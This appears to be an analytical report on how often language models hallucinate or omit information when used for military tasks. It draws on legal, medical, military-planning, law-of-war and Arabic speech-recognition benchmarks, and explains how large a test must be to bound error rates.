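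Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so these totals can't be converted into error rates. They also leave out every false citation that no court noticed. The growth could come from more use of AI, worse checking or more alert judges. A count of military AI incidents would have the same problems, and many incidents would stay secret.

The cases do show that false material can get past several readers. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a federal appeals court took a case away in October 2026 from a Mississippi judge whose restraining order cited a nonexistent decision, invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have reached the public record. In a military headquarters, an analyst and the officer who signs the report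 would fill these roles.

### Summaries and advice in medicine

Medical researchers more often give the model the document it needs, so their work is a better guide to military summaries. Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested the model on data from another institution and only one analysed the risk to patients. Most published rates therefore describe performance on familiar data, without the distribution shift that concerns a military buyer.

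Language models appear to struggle with terse specialist reports even when given the full text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* concerns reports on thrombectomy, an operation that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Four models hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25%, despite further training on such reports. About 45% of the errors gave the wrong side for the blood vessel, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. According to the study, models may combine terms wrongly because the reports constantly repeat left and right and use short labels such as M1 and A1. Field reports are full of compass directions, grid references and short unit designations, so this is probably the most worrying medical result for an intelligence officer.

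Few studies count omissions, but *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports both hallucinations and omissions for models that recommended treatment for stroke patients. With a single model, the average hallucination rate was 33.6% and the average omission rate was 38.5%. When several model agents shared the work, hallucinations fell to 20.6% and omissions to 24.5%.

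*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared a model's notes with physicians' notes used to hand emergency patients over to the next team. Reviewers scored the notes from 1 to 5. The model's notes averaged 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while the physicians' averaged 4.90 and 4.50. The model's notes were good on average, but only 65% of them earned full marks for correctness, compared with 91% of the physicians'.

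Other medical tests score answers with points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has 48,562 grading criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication and other qualities, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion adds or subtracts points, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). A model that invents a drug dose could get the same total as one that explains a correct dose badly. A HealthBench score therefore helps a buyer rank models, but the buyer cannot convert it into an error rate.

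Many medical studies do not measure false statements. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had measured them. One counted three invented cognitive test scores from GPT-4 and 27 from Llama 2. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers.

### Why the published rates differ

Much of the range comes from differences in what the researchers measured:

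| Study | What the model had | What counted as an error | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Its memory | An answer that conflicts with court records | Questions | 58–88% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Retrieved legal documents | A false statement or an unsupported citation | Questions | 17–33% |
| Liu and colleagues | A drafting task | A nonexistent or misnamed case | Citations | about 1–25% |
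| Demir | A passage and a list of holdings | Picking a holding when none is right | Questions with no right holding | 38–86% |

The unit matters because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. If each statement is false with probability p, and the errors are independent, an answer with n statements contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A brief with ten citations would have about a 49% chance of containing an invented one at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, and about a 12% chance at the best GPT-4o rate. Errors tend to cluster, so the true chances are probably somewhat lower. Of the three legal products, Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate and the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A vendor's error rate per sentence and a critic's error rate per document may differ even when both describe the same output.

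Researchers also choose how hard the questions are. Dahl and colleagues spread their sample evenly over years and regions, so it included far more forgotten cases than a lawyer would normally look up. More than a third of Magesh and colleagues' questions concerned recent changes in the law or disagreements between courts. Such questions are good for finding weaknesses but overstate the error rate in routine work. Military work may be closer to these hard questions, because staff already know the routine facts and turn to a model for the obscure ones.

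Error rates vary widely between models and subjects even when the definition of an error stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in 40 research fields, where the share of invented citations ranged from 14% to 95%. In the paper's own tests, systems with web search still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

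### Whether the rates carry over to military work

Error rates will probably be higher in military work. Most downloadable models could not recall Thai statutes, which are public, so their recall of unpublished operation orders should be worse. The errors on obscure district court cases also suggest higher rates in military work.

Military sources are also harder to check. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but an analyst usually cannot ask the speakers in an intercept what they meant. Checking is difficult even when the sources are open. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. Some failures occurred because the model could not open the relevant records,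 a problem that would be much worse with compartmented intelligence.

In law, adversaries tend to reduce the harm from errors because opposing counsel gains by exposing a false citation, whereas a military enemy gains by leaving a false report alone or planting one. The Alzheimer's review cites evidence that models wrote detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. Users can also introduce false premises by accident. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that people without legal training will often build their misconceptions into a question and that the model will accept them. Trained analysts can be expected to word their questions better, but a question such as "which brigade will cross on Thursday?" still assumes that a crossing will happen.

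The main reason to expect lower error rates is that in many military tasks the model is given the document it needs. The legal tools with retrieval beat GPT-4, and search helped most of the models on Thai law. Military staff can also restrict a model to narrow jobs, such as pulling dates and unit names out of a report. In the Alzheimer's review, models got some of their best ratings on structured extraction and some of their worst on diagnosis.

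Today's models are much better than those of 2023, so the 58% and 88% figures almost certainly overstate how often a current model would fail on the same questions. But error rates rose at GPT-5.1 and in the Haiku family, so a buyer cannot assume that each new release lowers an old rate by a fixed amount.

The case for expecting higher error rates on military material than on civilian material is strongest when the model works from memory. When it summarises a supplied document in ordinary prose, the civilian rates are a reasonable starting point. For reports full of codes and abbreviations, the thrombectomy result is a safer guide than the lowest medical figures. These rates cannot replace a test on military material, but they help to decide how large the test should be. If the true error rate is 17%, a trial on 50 reports will show about eight or nine errors. If it is 1%, the same trial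 has a 60% chance of showing none, and a buyer would need about 300 reports in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

The table pairs military tasks with the civilian results that resemble them most.

| Military task | Fairest civilian guide | Result | Likely difference in military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts about an obscure unit without documents | Dahl and colleagues | 58–88% of answers wrong | Newer models lower it; missing training data raises it |
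| Answer a question from retrieved reports | Magesh and colleagues | 17–33% of questions drew a hallucination | Higher if the reports conflict or contain deception |
| Cite the rule or order behind a target nomination | Liu and colleagues | 1.23–6.57% of citations invented by newer models | Higher for orders that were never public |
| Match a report to a unit that may not be on the list | Demir | 38–86% wrong picks when no option was right | Lower with stronger models |
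| Apply rules that have recently changed | Akarajaradwong and colleagues | 0.45 points lost out of 10 when given the wrong version | Higher stakes for a similar error |
| Summarise a terse technical report | Thrombectomy study | 23–25% hallucination rate | Higher with unfamiliar codes |
| Brief the next watch | Emergency handoff study | 4.52 out of 5 for correctness, against 4.90 for physicians | Lower scores if sources are fragmentary |
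| Recommend an action from supplied facts | Stroke study | 21–34% hallucination, 25–39% omission | Higher where the enemy reacts |

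## Testing models on military planning, doctrine and law

In 2026 researchers published three tests of language models on military work, and the results differed widely. The best models correctly answered about 95% of multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. When models had to analyse the documents for a fictional crisis, the best one got 62% of the graded items right. In scenarios drawn from past conflicts, average scores for tactical plans ranged from 0.84 out of 1 for a leading commercial model to 0.17 for one small enough to run on a laptop.

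### Planning from a packet of documents

When an American joint headquarters receives an order, its staff begins with mission analysis. Before proposing a plan, they read everything available and list the tasks, limits, facts, assumptions, risks and missing information. An error here carries into every later step. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on this work. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the US military.

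Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places, such as an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. Each crisis has a packet of ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and lists of forces. The packets range from about 36,000 to about 243,000 characters. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. The packets had never appeared online, so no model could have memorised them. Each model received the whole packet in its prompt and had to write a brief of at most 3,000 words from those documents alone.

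The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Of these, 1,100 are requirements, which describe something a sound brief should contain. The other 157 describe a specific mistake, such as stating as fact that an Iranian proxy was responsible when the intelligence summary gives this only moderate confidence. A requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on its importance, and a mistake costs 5 or 9 points. The score is:

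S = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / points for all requirements

A perfect brief scores 1 and an empty one scores 0. Suppose a crisis had three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one possible mistake with a 9-point penalty. A brief that met only the first two requirements and avoided the mistake would score 14/16, or about 0.88. A brief that met all three but made the mistake would score (16 − 9)/16, or about 0.44.

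The table shows seven of the twenty models. "Items correct" weights every item equally and counts an avoided mistake as correct, so an empty brief would score about 12%.

| Model | Items correct | Weighted score | Listed mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 61.8% | 0.574 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 58.3% | 0.540 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 56.2% | 0.514 | 4.0 |
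| GLM-5.3 (downloadable) | 55.6% | 0.505 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.4% | 0.485 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40.9% | 0.340 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, downloadable) | 37.8% | 0.302 | 4.5 |

With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so the test can separate the top of the ranking from the bottom but not neighbouring models. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini are all available on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, and Grok 4.6 scored 0.20 higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The portal's versions may differ from those tested, but that gap is a reason for users not to assume that the models are interchangeable.

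### What the briefs left out

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues pooled results from sixteen of the models to see which requirements the briefs missed. The briefs met 58.1% of the requirements whose answer is stated outright in a single document, 49.0% of those that require combining facts from several places, and only 33.4% of those that call for a judgment no document contains.

The briefs omitted even stated facts unpredictably. The Cuba packet has a table naming seven partner governments. One brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". Another of its briefs on the crisis named all seven, so the model could find the names and fit them within the word limit. The first brief also listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses and separately called for releasing evidence about killings, but it never explained how protecting civilians would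 weaken the regime, which was the judgment the planners wanted.

A keyword search of the grader's explanations sorted 31,882 unmet requirements. About 60% were omissions, 8% were incomplete answers, and fewer than 2% were wrong or unsupported statements. The search could not classify another 28%. Checking each sentence of a brief against its source would miss the omissions, so a better check is to have a planner list what the brief must contain before reading it.

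The models may confabulate more often than the low share of wrong statements suggests. Most items describe something a brief should include, so a brief usually fails an item by leaving it out. The grader also never saw the packet, so it could not detect an invented detail that no item anticipated.

The items that describe mistakes give some idea of the false content in the briefs. The models averaged between three and five of these mistakes per brief, about two of them from the most serious category. Mistakes were especially common where a brief had to list known facts. The models made 44% of the mistakes possible there, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact.

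The briefs met 72% of the requirements about the limits on an operation, but only 38% of those about upcoming decisions and 31% of those about the information a commander would need to make them. The same pattern appeared in the 285 briefs that stayed under the word limit, so the limit does not explain it.

Without the length limit, the average score rose by about 0.10, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. Some omissions were therefore failures to choose what mattered most. A staff could ask for a longer brief, but it would take longer to read. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped less. It changed the scores of five models by at most 0.08 and slightly lowered one of them.

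### How far to trust the grades

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 graded every brief. To check its grades, four trained military planners graded a sample of 190 items. The planners' agreement with one another was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the items where they had a majority. A Google model that regraded the briefs ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking does not seem to depend on OpenAI's grader.

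The count of mistakes is less reliable. The planners reached a majority on 22 sampled items about the most serious mistakes. GPT-5.6 judged that the brief contained the mistake in 45% of these items, while the planners' majority judged that it did in 9%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that GPT-5.6 reported far too many mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing instructions, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief contained the mistake. They corrected the wording of 13 such items before the main test, but the figure of three to five mistakes per brief is still rough.

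MA-Bench cannot show that models plan worse than people, because no human staff took the test. A planning team needs a week or more to write the kind of brief it requires, and the researchers used their experts' time to write requirements instead. Nobody knows whether experienced officers with the same packet and word limit would get 60% of the items right or 90%. A content filter cut short nine briefs by Claude Fable 5.1, which lowered that model's score.

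Scale AI may benefit from evidence that general models need specialist testing or extra software before the military can use them. It has published the packets, requirements, briefs and grades, so a military could have its own planners regrade the briefs.

### Multiple-choice questions about the rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps course text on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from extracts of these documents, and people then checked that the extract supported the answer marked correct.

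The paper mentions 21 models, but its results table lists 20, most of them older or smaller. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%. GPT-5 Mini, one of the newer models, scored 94.3%, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Refusals were rare and hardly affected these scores.

The questions are probably too easy to separate good models from mediocre ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, scored 89.6%, within six points of the leaders. The source documents are public and very likely in the training data, as are many of the manuals that Park and colleagues used for their test, Salute-Bench. The wording can also reveal the answer. One sample question concerns an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. One wrong option forbids the attack whatever its military value, and the other permits it without restriction. The right option is the only moderate one, so a model could choose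 it without knowing any law.

Even so, a model that scores 95.4% gets roughly 24 questions about basic rules wrong. The models did worst on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Johns and colleagues consider it premature to use general models for military decision support without further controls. They also warn that a high score on their test shows competence at structured questions, not readiness to act alone.

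### Why a model can know a rule and fail to apply it

A multiple-choice question shows that a rule applies and lists the correct statement of it among the answers, but a planning packet does neither. Suppose a legal annex protects hospitals, a map table gives a hospital's coordinates, and an intelligence summary reports enemy guns beside that hospital but uses a local name for it. To state the restriction, a model has to notice all three facts, connect them, recall what the law requires and include the result in the brief. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete all four only 66% of the time.

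The scores are not directly comparable. A model that guesses on ARMOR 2025 has a one in three chance of being right, while MA-Bench gives no credit for partly meeting a requirement. The part of MA-Bench most like ARMOR 2025 is probably the one about limits on the operation, where briefs met 72% of the requirements. The drop from about 95% to 72% may largely reflect the difficulty of finding the relevant rules without being prompted. The 33.4% on inferred judgments reflects a harder task, since the model has to work out what the situation will demand.

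*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that recognising a rule's relevance is the difficult part. It measured how often models mentioned the legal limits in a scenario and how often their plans obeyed them. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned 90.4% of the limits and complied in 92.0% of cases, while the small model Llama-3.2-3B mentioned 25.4% and complied in 31.0%. The other models fell between these two, and compliance rose with recognition. A buyer should therefore test whether a model raises legal problems unprompted.

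### Scenarios from past conflicts

Li and colleagues asked nine models to command one side in 136 scenarios based on fighting since 1945. Three language models scored the plans for choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. They also checked whether the plans complied with international humanitarian law, using checklists written by military lawyers.

The paper reports the large models' quality scores by terrain, and the overall figures in the table are averages calculated from those scores.

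| Models | Plan quality (0 to 1) | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77–0.84 | 85–92% |
| Three large downloadable models | 0.65–0.71 | 76–82% |
| Three small models on a laptop | 0.17–0.22 | 31–39% |
| The same small models compressed to 4 bits | 0.10–0.15 | 8–15% |

Troops who cannot rely on a connection to a data centre may want a model that runs on local hardware. The small models in this test have about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and even in their best results, their decisions broke the law in most of the cases that tested it. Storing each of a model's internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model smaller, but doing so cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. Compression cut the time per decision by about 35%, from 27–31 seconds to 17–20 seconds, still far above the five-second limit that the researchers set for tactical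 use.

Li and colleagues did not compress the large models, so these figures do not show how 4-bit storage would affect them. A buyer should test the compressed version that the vendor will install rather than rely on a score for the full version.

The researchers also removed sentences from the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences missing, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. When they instead replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the same model scored 0.48. The paper's conclusion describes a catastrophic collapse when 40% of the information is degraded. That fits the result for conflicting reports, but when sentences were missing, the sharp drop came at 60%.

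Some of this decline was unavoidable, because no planner can aim at enemy guns whose location the researchers have deleted. The paper has no human scores for comparison, and its scoring categories give no points for asking a question or waiting for better reports, although either may be the right response. The behaviour Li and colleagues describe is more worrying than the scores. Models often fell back on comparing troop numbers when terrain and civilian locations were missing, and they tended to choose one report and ignore the other when reports conflicted.

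A sample answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 shows how a plan can discuss the law and still fail. In the scenario, rebels hold a building next to a maternity hospital. The plan barred tanks from firing at the building so that it would not collapse onto the hospital. But it also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, including vehicles in the courtyard that the building shares with the hospital. It also called for a fake helicopter attack to frighten the rebels during a dust storm, even though the plan described the helicopters as grounded by that storm.

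### Problems in how WARBENCH was built

The scenarios are less historical than the description "past conflicts" suggests. The researchers gathered material from conflict databases and had DeepSeek-R1, another language model, resolve contradictions between sources. They then structured the result as a wargame, added legal dilemmas based on Red Cross cases and removed the names. Human experts spent three to five hours reviewing each scenario. In the published example, four tanks have 18 main-gun rounds left between them. Conflict databases rarely record such details, so some of the material is probably invented. The scenarios can still serve as planning exercises, but a buyer cannot use the scores to judge how a model would have performed in the real battle.

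A model might also recognise a famous battle even with the names removed. The researchers discarded scenarios that models appeared to remember, but their more rigorous test needs internal data that only the downloadable models provide. They used a weaker check on the closed commercial models, so memory may account for part of those models' lead.

The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the nine models being scored. In a check of 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts on 85% to 93% of the legal verdicts. The reported percentages imply that only 13 of the 27 scenarios involved lawful plans. Wrongly condemning just one of those would give a judge a false alarm rate of 7.7%, so the check is a poor measure of how often judges condemn lawful plans. Despite these problems, the large gap between small and large models is probably real, but the differences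 of a few points between leading models may not be.

Li and colleagues also call explicit reasoning a highly effective safeguard. In their test, turning on the models' reasoning modes raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They recommend telling a model to list three legal limits before it proposes a plan, which takes little effort, but they did not test this instruction separately.

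### The US Air Force's experiments

The strongest published evidence in favour of AI planning comes from the Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, in which software teams built planning tools in short sprints and compared the tools' results with those of military crews. The public accounts do not identify which tools used language models, so the results are evidence about AI planning software in general.

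DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, was about choosing weapons for given targets. Tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were as accurate as human crews, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and officials said a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%.

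Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the wider programme, was more cautious. He told reporters that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds while people needed 16 minutes for three, but that not all of the machines' plans would have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude's account is compatible with the official one if the human crews also made many errors. But speed makes even rare errors harder to manage, because a tool that generates 6,000 options and gets 97% of them right still produces 180 bad ones, which someone with enough expertise has to find.

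DASH 3, held that September, gave better results. American, British and Canadian personnel planned operations such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account by the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports that the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for plans made by people. People took about 19 minutes and the tools less than one. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said his team saw no hallucinations, but added that language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms could still produce them.

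The experiment's conditions favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and tools received the same background material of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned the spreadsheets in it and rewritten the narrative text for its software. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

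The experiment also did little to test the weakness that General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully model weather, so staff had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. Henley does not say how many plans the results are based on, so readers cannot calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

DASH 3 is still good evidence that software can beat people at a well-defined planning task when those people are under time pressure and working outside their normal training. The tool had clean data and clear limits, unlike the models in MA-Bench. A buyer should ask how much of a vendor's result depends on data preparation, and whether staff could repeat that preparation while reports arrive every few minutes.

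### How many cases a test needs

The pace reported for Maven at the start of the Iran war was about 1,000 targets in a day. At that pace, a serious error in 1% of target files would mean about ten such errors a day, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about one. A buyer would need a large test to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

If the true error rate is p, and each case is independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

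(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.1%. The table gives exact limits for several test sizes, including those of the three benchmarks.

| Independent cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (the number of crises in MA-Bench) | 26% |
| 136 (the scenarios in WARBENCH) | 2.2% |
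| 300 | 1.0% |
| 519 (the questions in ARMOR 2025) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the model makes one serious error in n cases, the upper limit on its serious-error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the buyer would need roughly 4,700 cases to stay below 0.1%. The buyer must also define a serious error before the test starts, because it is tempting to reclassify the only failure afterwards.

The cases have to be independent. Asking a model to write 300 briefs about each of ten crises produces 3,000 briefs but tests only ten situations. Messages from one unit on one day share the same codes, speakers and events, so they also tend to fail together. If cases come in groups of m, and the correlation between errors within a group is r, the effective number of cases is roughly

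n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Suppose a test uses 100 messages from each of 30 days, and the correlation between messages from the same day (r) is 0.05. The 3,000 messages give as much information as about 500 independent ones, so if the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%.

Checkers also miss errors. If they catch 80% of serious errors, the buyer needs 3,750 cases (3,000/0.8) to support the same claim. Checkers will catch more omissions if they have an expert's list of required points.

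The calculation applies only to the kind of data in the test. Testing a model on three thousand clean summaries of training exercises does not establish an upper limit on its error rate for intercepts from a new front, where the language and the enemy's behaviour differ. The test cases should come from the units, sources and period in which staff will use the model, with poor recordings and conflicting reports in their usual proportions. Rare but dangerous cases, such as a hospital beside a target, need a separate test because a random sample of recent traffic may contain few of them.

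A test of this size is realistic for narrow tasks, such as extracting a time and place from a report, because a clerk can check each answer in a minute or two. It is much harder for planning, where Li and colleagues spent three to five hours on each scenario. At that rate, 3,000 scenarios would take about 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of one person's work. By then the vendor would have replaced the model several times, and each replacement needs its own test.

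## Translating intercepts, dialects and mixed-language messages

Unlike the documents in a planning packet, an intercepted phone call is often in a language the staff can't understand. Software or a linguist has to transcribe it, identify the language and dialect, translate the text, and work out what the slang means and whom the speakers are discussing.

| Stage | Typical error | What the analyst sees |
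|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | Words missed, misheard or added | A fluent sentence, a blank, or one phrase repeated many times |
| Identifying language and dialect | A word read as if it belonged to another variety | A sensible sentence with the wrong meaning |
| Translation | The wrong sense of an ambiguous word, or a detail the original lacks | Ordinary prose in the analyst's language |
| Interpretation | A code word taken literally, or the wrong person behind a nickname | A claim about a real person or event |

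### Speech to text

Researchers usually measure transcription by word error rate:

word error rate = (words changed + words missed + words added) / words spoken

*Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve speech recognisers on 120 hours of standard Arabic and eight dialects. The researchers work for EchoNova AI of Dubai, which makes the recogniser that came first. Its figures for rivals therefore call for some caution, though it released 20 hours of the test and its scoring code. The table shows word error rates for four of the rivals.

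| Variety | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | OpenAI gpt-transcribe | OpenAI Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% | 14.7% |
| Egyptian | 13.3% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| Saudi | 16.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 31.1% |
| Syrian | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 39.6% |
| Lebanese | 23.1% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 45.4% |

Microsoft's system makes about half as many errors as Whisper, an older model that anyone can download. But both make a little over three times as many errors on Lebanese Arabic as on standard Arabic, so the relative gap has not closed.

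If errors were independent across words, gpt-transcribe would get a ten-word message entirely right about 45% of the time in standard Arabic and 3% in Lebanese. Many of the errors are harmless, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a test may count a valid variant as wrong. Others reverse the meaning. A Palestinian speaker can say "I know" as *ba'raf* and "I don't know" as *ba'rafish*, so dropping the ending turns "I don't know" into "I know". *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that short grammatical endings are among the things weaker recognisers most often drop or change.

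Ghahroodi and colleagues recorded new speech in 17 dialects, so no recogniser could have trained on it. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had a word error rate of 34.9% overall, 33.6% on Levantine dialects (which include Palestinian, Syrian and Lebanese) and 28.3% on Iraqi and Ahwazi Arabic (the latter from Iran's Khuzestan province). Its worst result was 49.7% on Egyptian, which was the easiest dialect for all four systems in the table above. These estimates are rough because there were only about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, but the conflicting Egyptian results suggest that the speakers and topics affect accuracy as much as the dialect does.

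Intercepts will probably be harder than either test. Ghahroodi's speakers described pictures. In *Bulbul*, Ashraf, Alansari and colleagues (2026) removed slang and politically sensitive material from sentences, then had 275 people from 11 Arab countries read them aloud. Intercepted calls are likely to contain a good deal of both and to be heard over a poor line.

### Words nobody said

Whisper and many newer recognisers write a transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, so they can produce fluent text that has no basis in the audio. Khaled and colleagues counted 131 runaway transcripts from Whisper in 53,597 clips, or about one in 400, defining a runaway as a transcript with more than 50 words that was over five times as long as the correct one. They did not measure this failure fairly for the commercial services, because they retried runaway results up to three times and kept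 the first normal one. They also trimmed phrases that a system repeated more than ten times, which lowered Gemini's overall error rate from 19.95% to 16.13%.

Some invented text is easy to spot. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) reports that Whisper inserted the Arabic for "subscribe to the channel" and a credit naming a translator, both probably learned from video subtitles. An analyst would ignore these phrases, but might believe an invented sentence about a delivery.

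In *Arab Voices* (2026), the same version of Whisper had a word error rate of 139% on Iraqi Arabic. The rate can exceed 100% only if the model adds words, in this case at least 39 for every 100 spoken. The best of the 14 models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, still had a rate of 55%. On Ghahroodi's Iraqi and Ahwazi recordings, Whisper's rate was 47.5%, about a third as high as in *Arab Voices*. A buyer who relied on either figure could badly misjudge how well the model would transcribe calls from a particular network.

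### Why spoken language is hard for these models

Arabic speakers write mostly in standard Arabic but talk in dialect, so the web contains far more standard Arabic than dialect. Developers can collect dialect audio, but few people publish accurate transcripts of it. Lebanese made up less than 2% of the dialect-labelled Arabic audio that Khaled and colleagues used for training, while standard Arabic made up just under half. Their speech recogniser often wrote Lebanese words in their standard forms, and Lebanese was the only dialect on which it performed clearly worse than Microsoft's. Replacing dialect words with standard ones may keep the meaning, but it removes clues to where the speaker comes from.

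Inconsistent spelling also makes messages harder to find. People write the Levantine word for "now", *halla'*, in at least three ways, so a search for one spelling misses messages that use the others. Persian and Pashto present similar problems, although the Arabic error rates do not transfer to them. Persian speakers write *mikhāham* for "I want" but usually say *mikhām*. Pashto speakers pronounce one letter differently by region, so the language is called "Pashto" in Kandahar and "Pakhto" in Peshawar.

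Tokenization also puts languages other than English at a disadvantage. Developers build a model's token vocabulary from mostly English text, so a common English word is usually a single token. UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores an English letter as one byte and an Arabic or Cyrillic letter as two, so a model that falls back on single bytes would read a rare five-letter Pashto word as ten tokens. The text then fills the context window faster, and the model has to recover the meaning from fragments it has seldom seen together. Newer vocabularies contain more whole words from widely used languages such as Arabic and Russian, but an unusual slang spelling can still be split into several tokens.

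### Choosing the language and translating it

*Mashi* means "OK" in Egypt and Lebanon but "no" in parts of Yemen. If someone asks whether a convoy is leaving tonight and the answer is *mashi*, software that assumes the wrong dialect will produce a clear translation with the opposite meaning. Checking the transcript against the audio will not reveal the error, because the transcript is correct.

Many Ukrainians mix Ukrainian and Russian within a sentence, and some words look the same in both languages but have different meanings. *Chas*, for example, means "time" in Ukrainian and "hour" in Russian. Software that assigns one language to a whole call will misread some of these words whichever language it picks. Lebanese speakers similarly mix Arabic with French and English, and a speech recogniser set to Arabic may turn a French or English word into an Arabic one that sounds like it.

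A translation can also contain information the speaker never gave. Persian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation usually has to choose one. An analyst might then rule out a female suspect because of a word the translation software supplied. The last stage, interpretation, depends even more on knowledge from outside the call. Thousands of men go by the nickname Abu Ali, and a model that has a file on one of them may treat the name as a reference to him.

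### Where newer models have narrowed the gap

*PolySpeech-100* (Yang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested speech comprehension rather than transcription. Models received a spoken passage in one of 110 languages and dialects, then answered a four-option question, so guessing would score about 25%.

| System | Ten major languages, including English | 81 languages with less data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 85% |
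| GPT-Audio mini | 84% | 54% |
| Whisper with Qwen2.5 | 84% | 48% |

Google's commercial model Gemini 3 Flash has closed much of the gap, although it still gets nearly three times as many questions wrong in the less-resourced languages. The OpenAI model tested was small, so its result does not show how well OpenAI's best model would do. The test probably overstates how well all the models understand Arabic dialects, because Yang and colleagues used computer-generated voices for them. A buyer also cannot infer from the group average how well Gemini understands Persian or Pashto.

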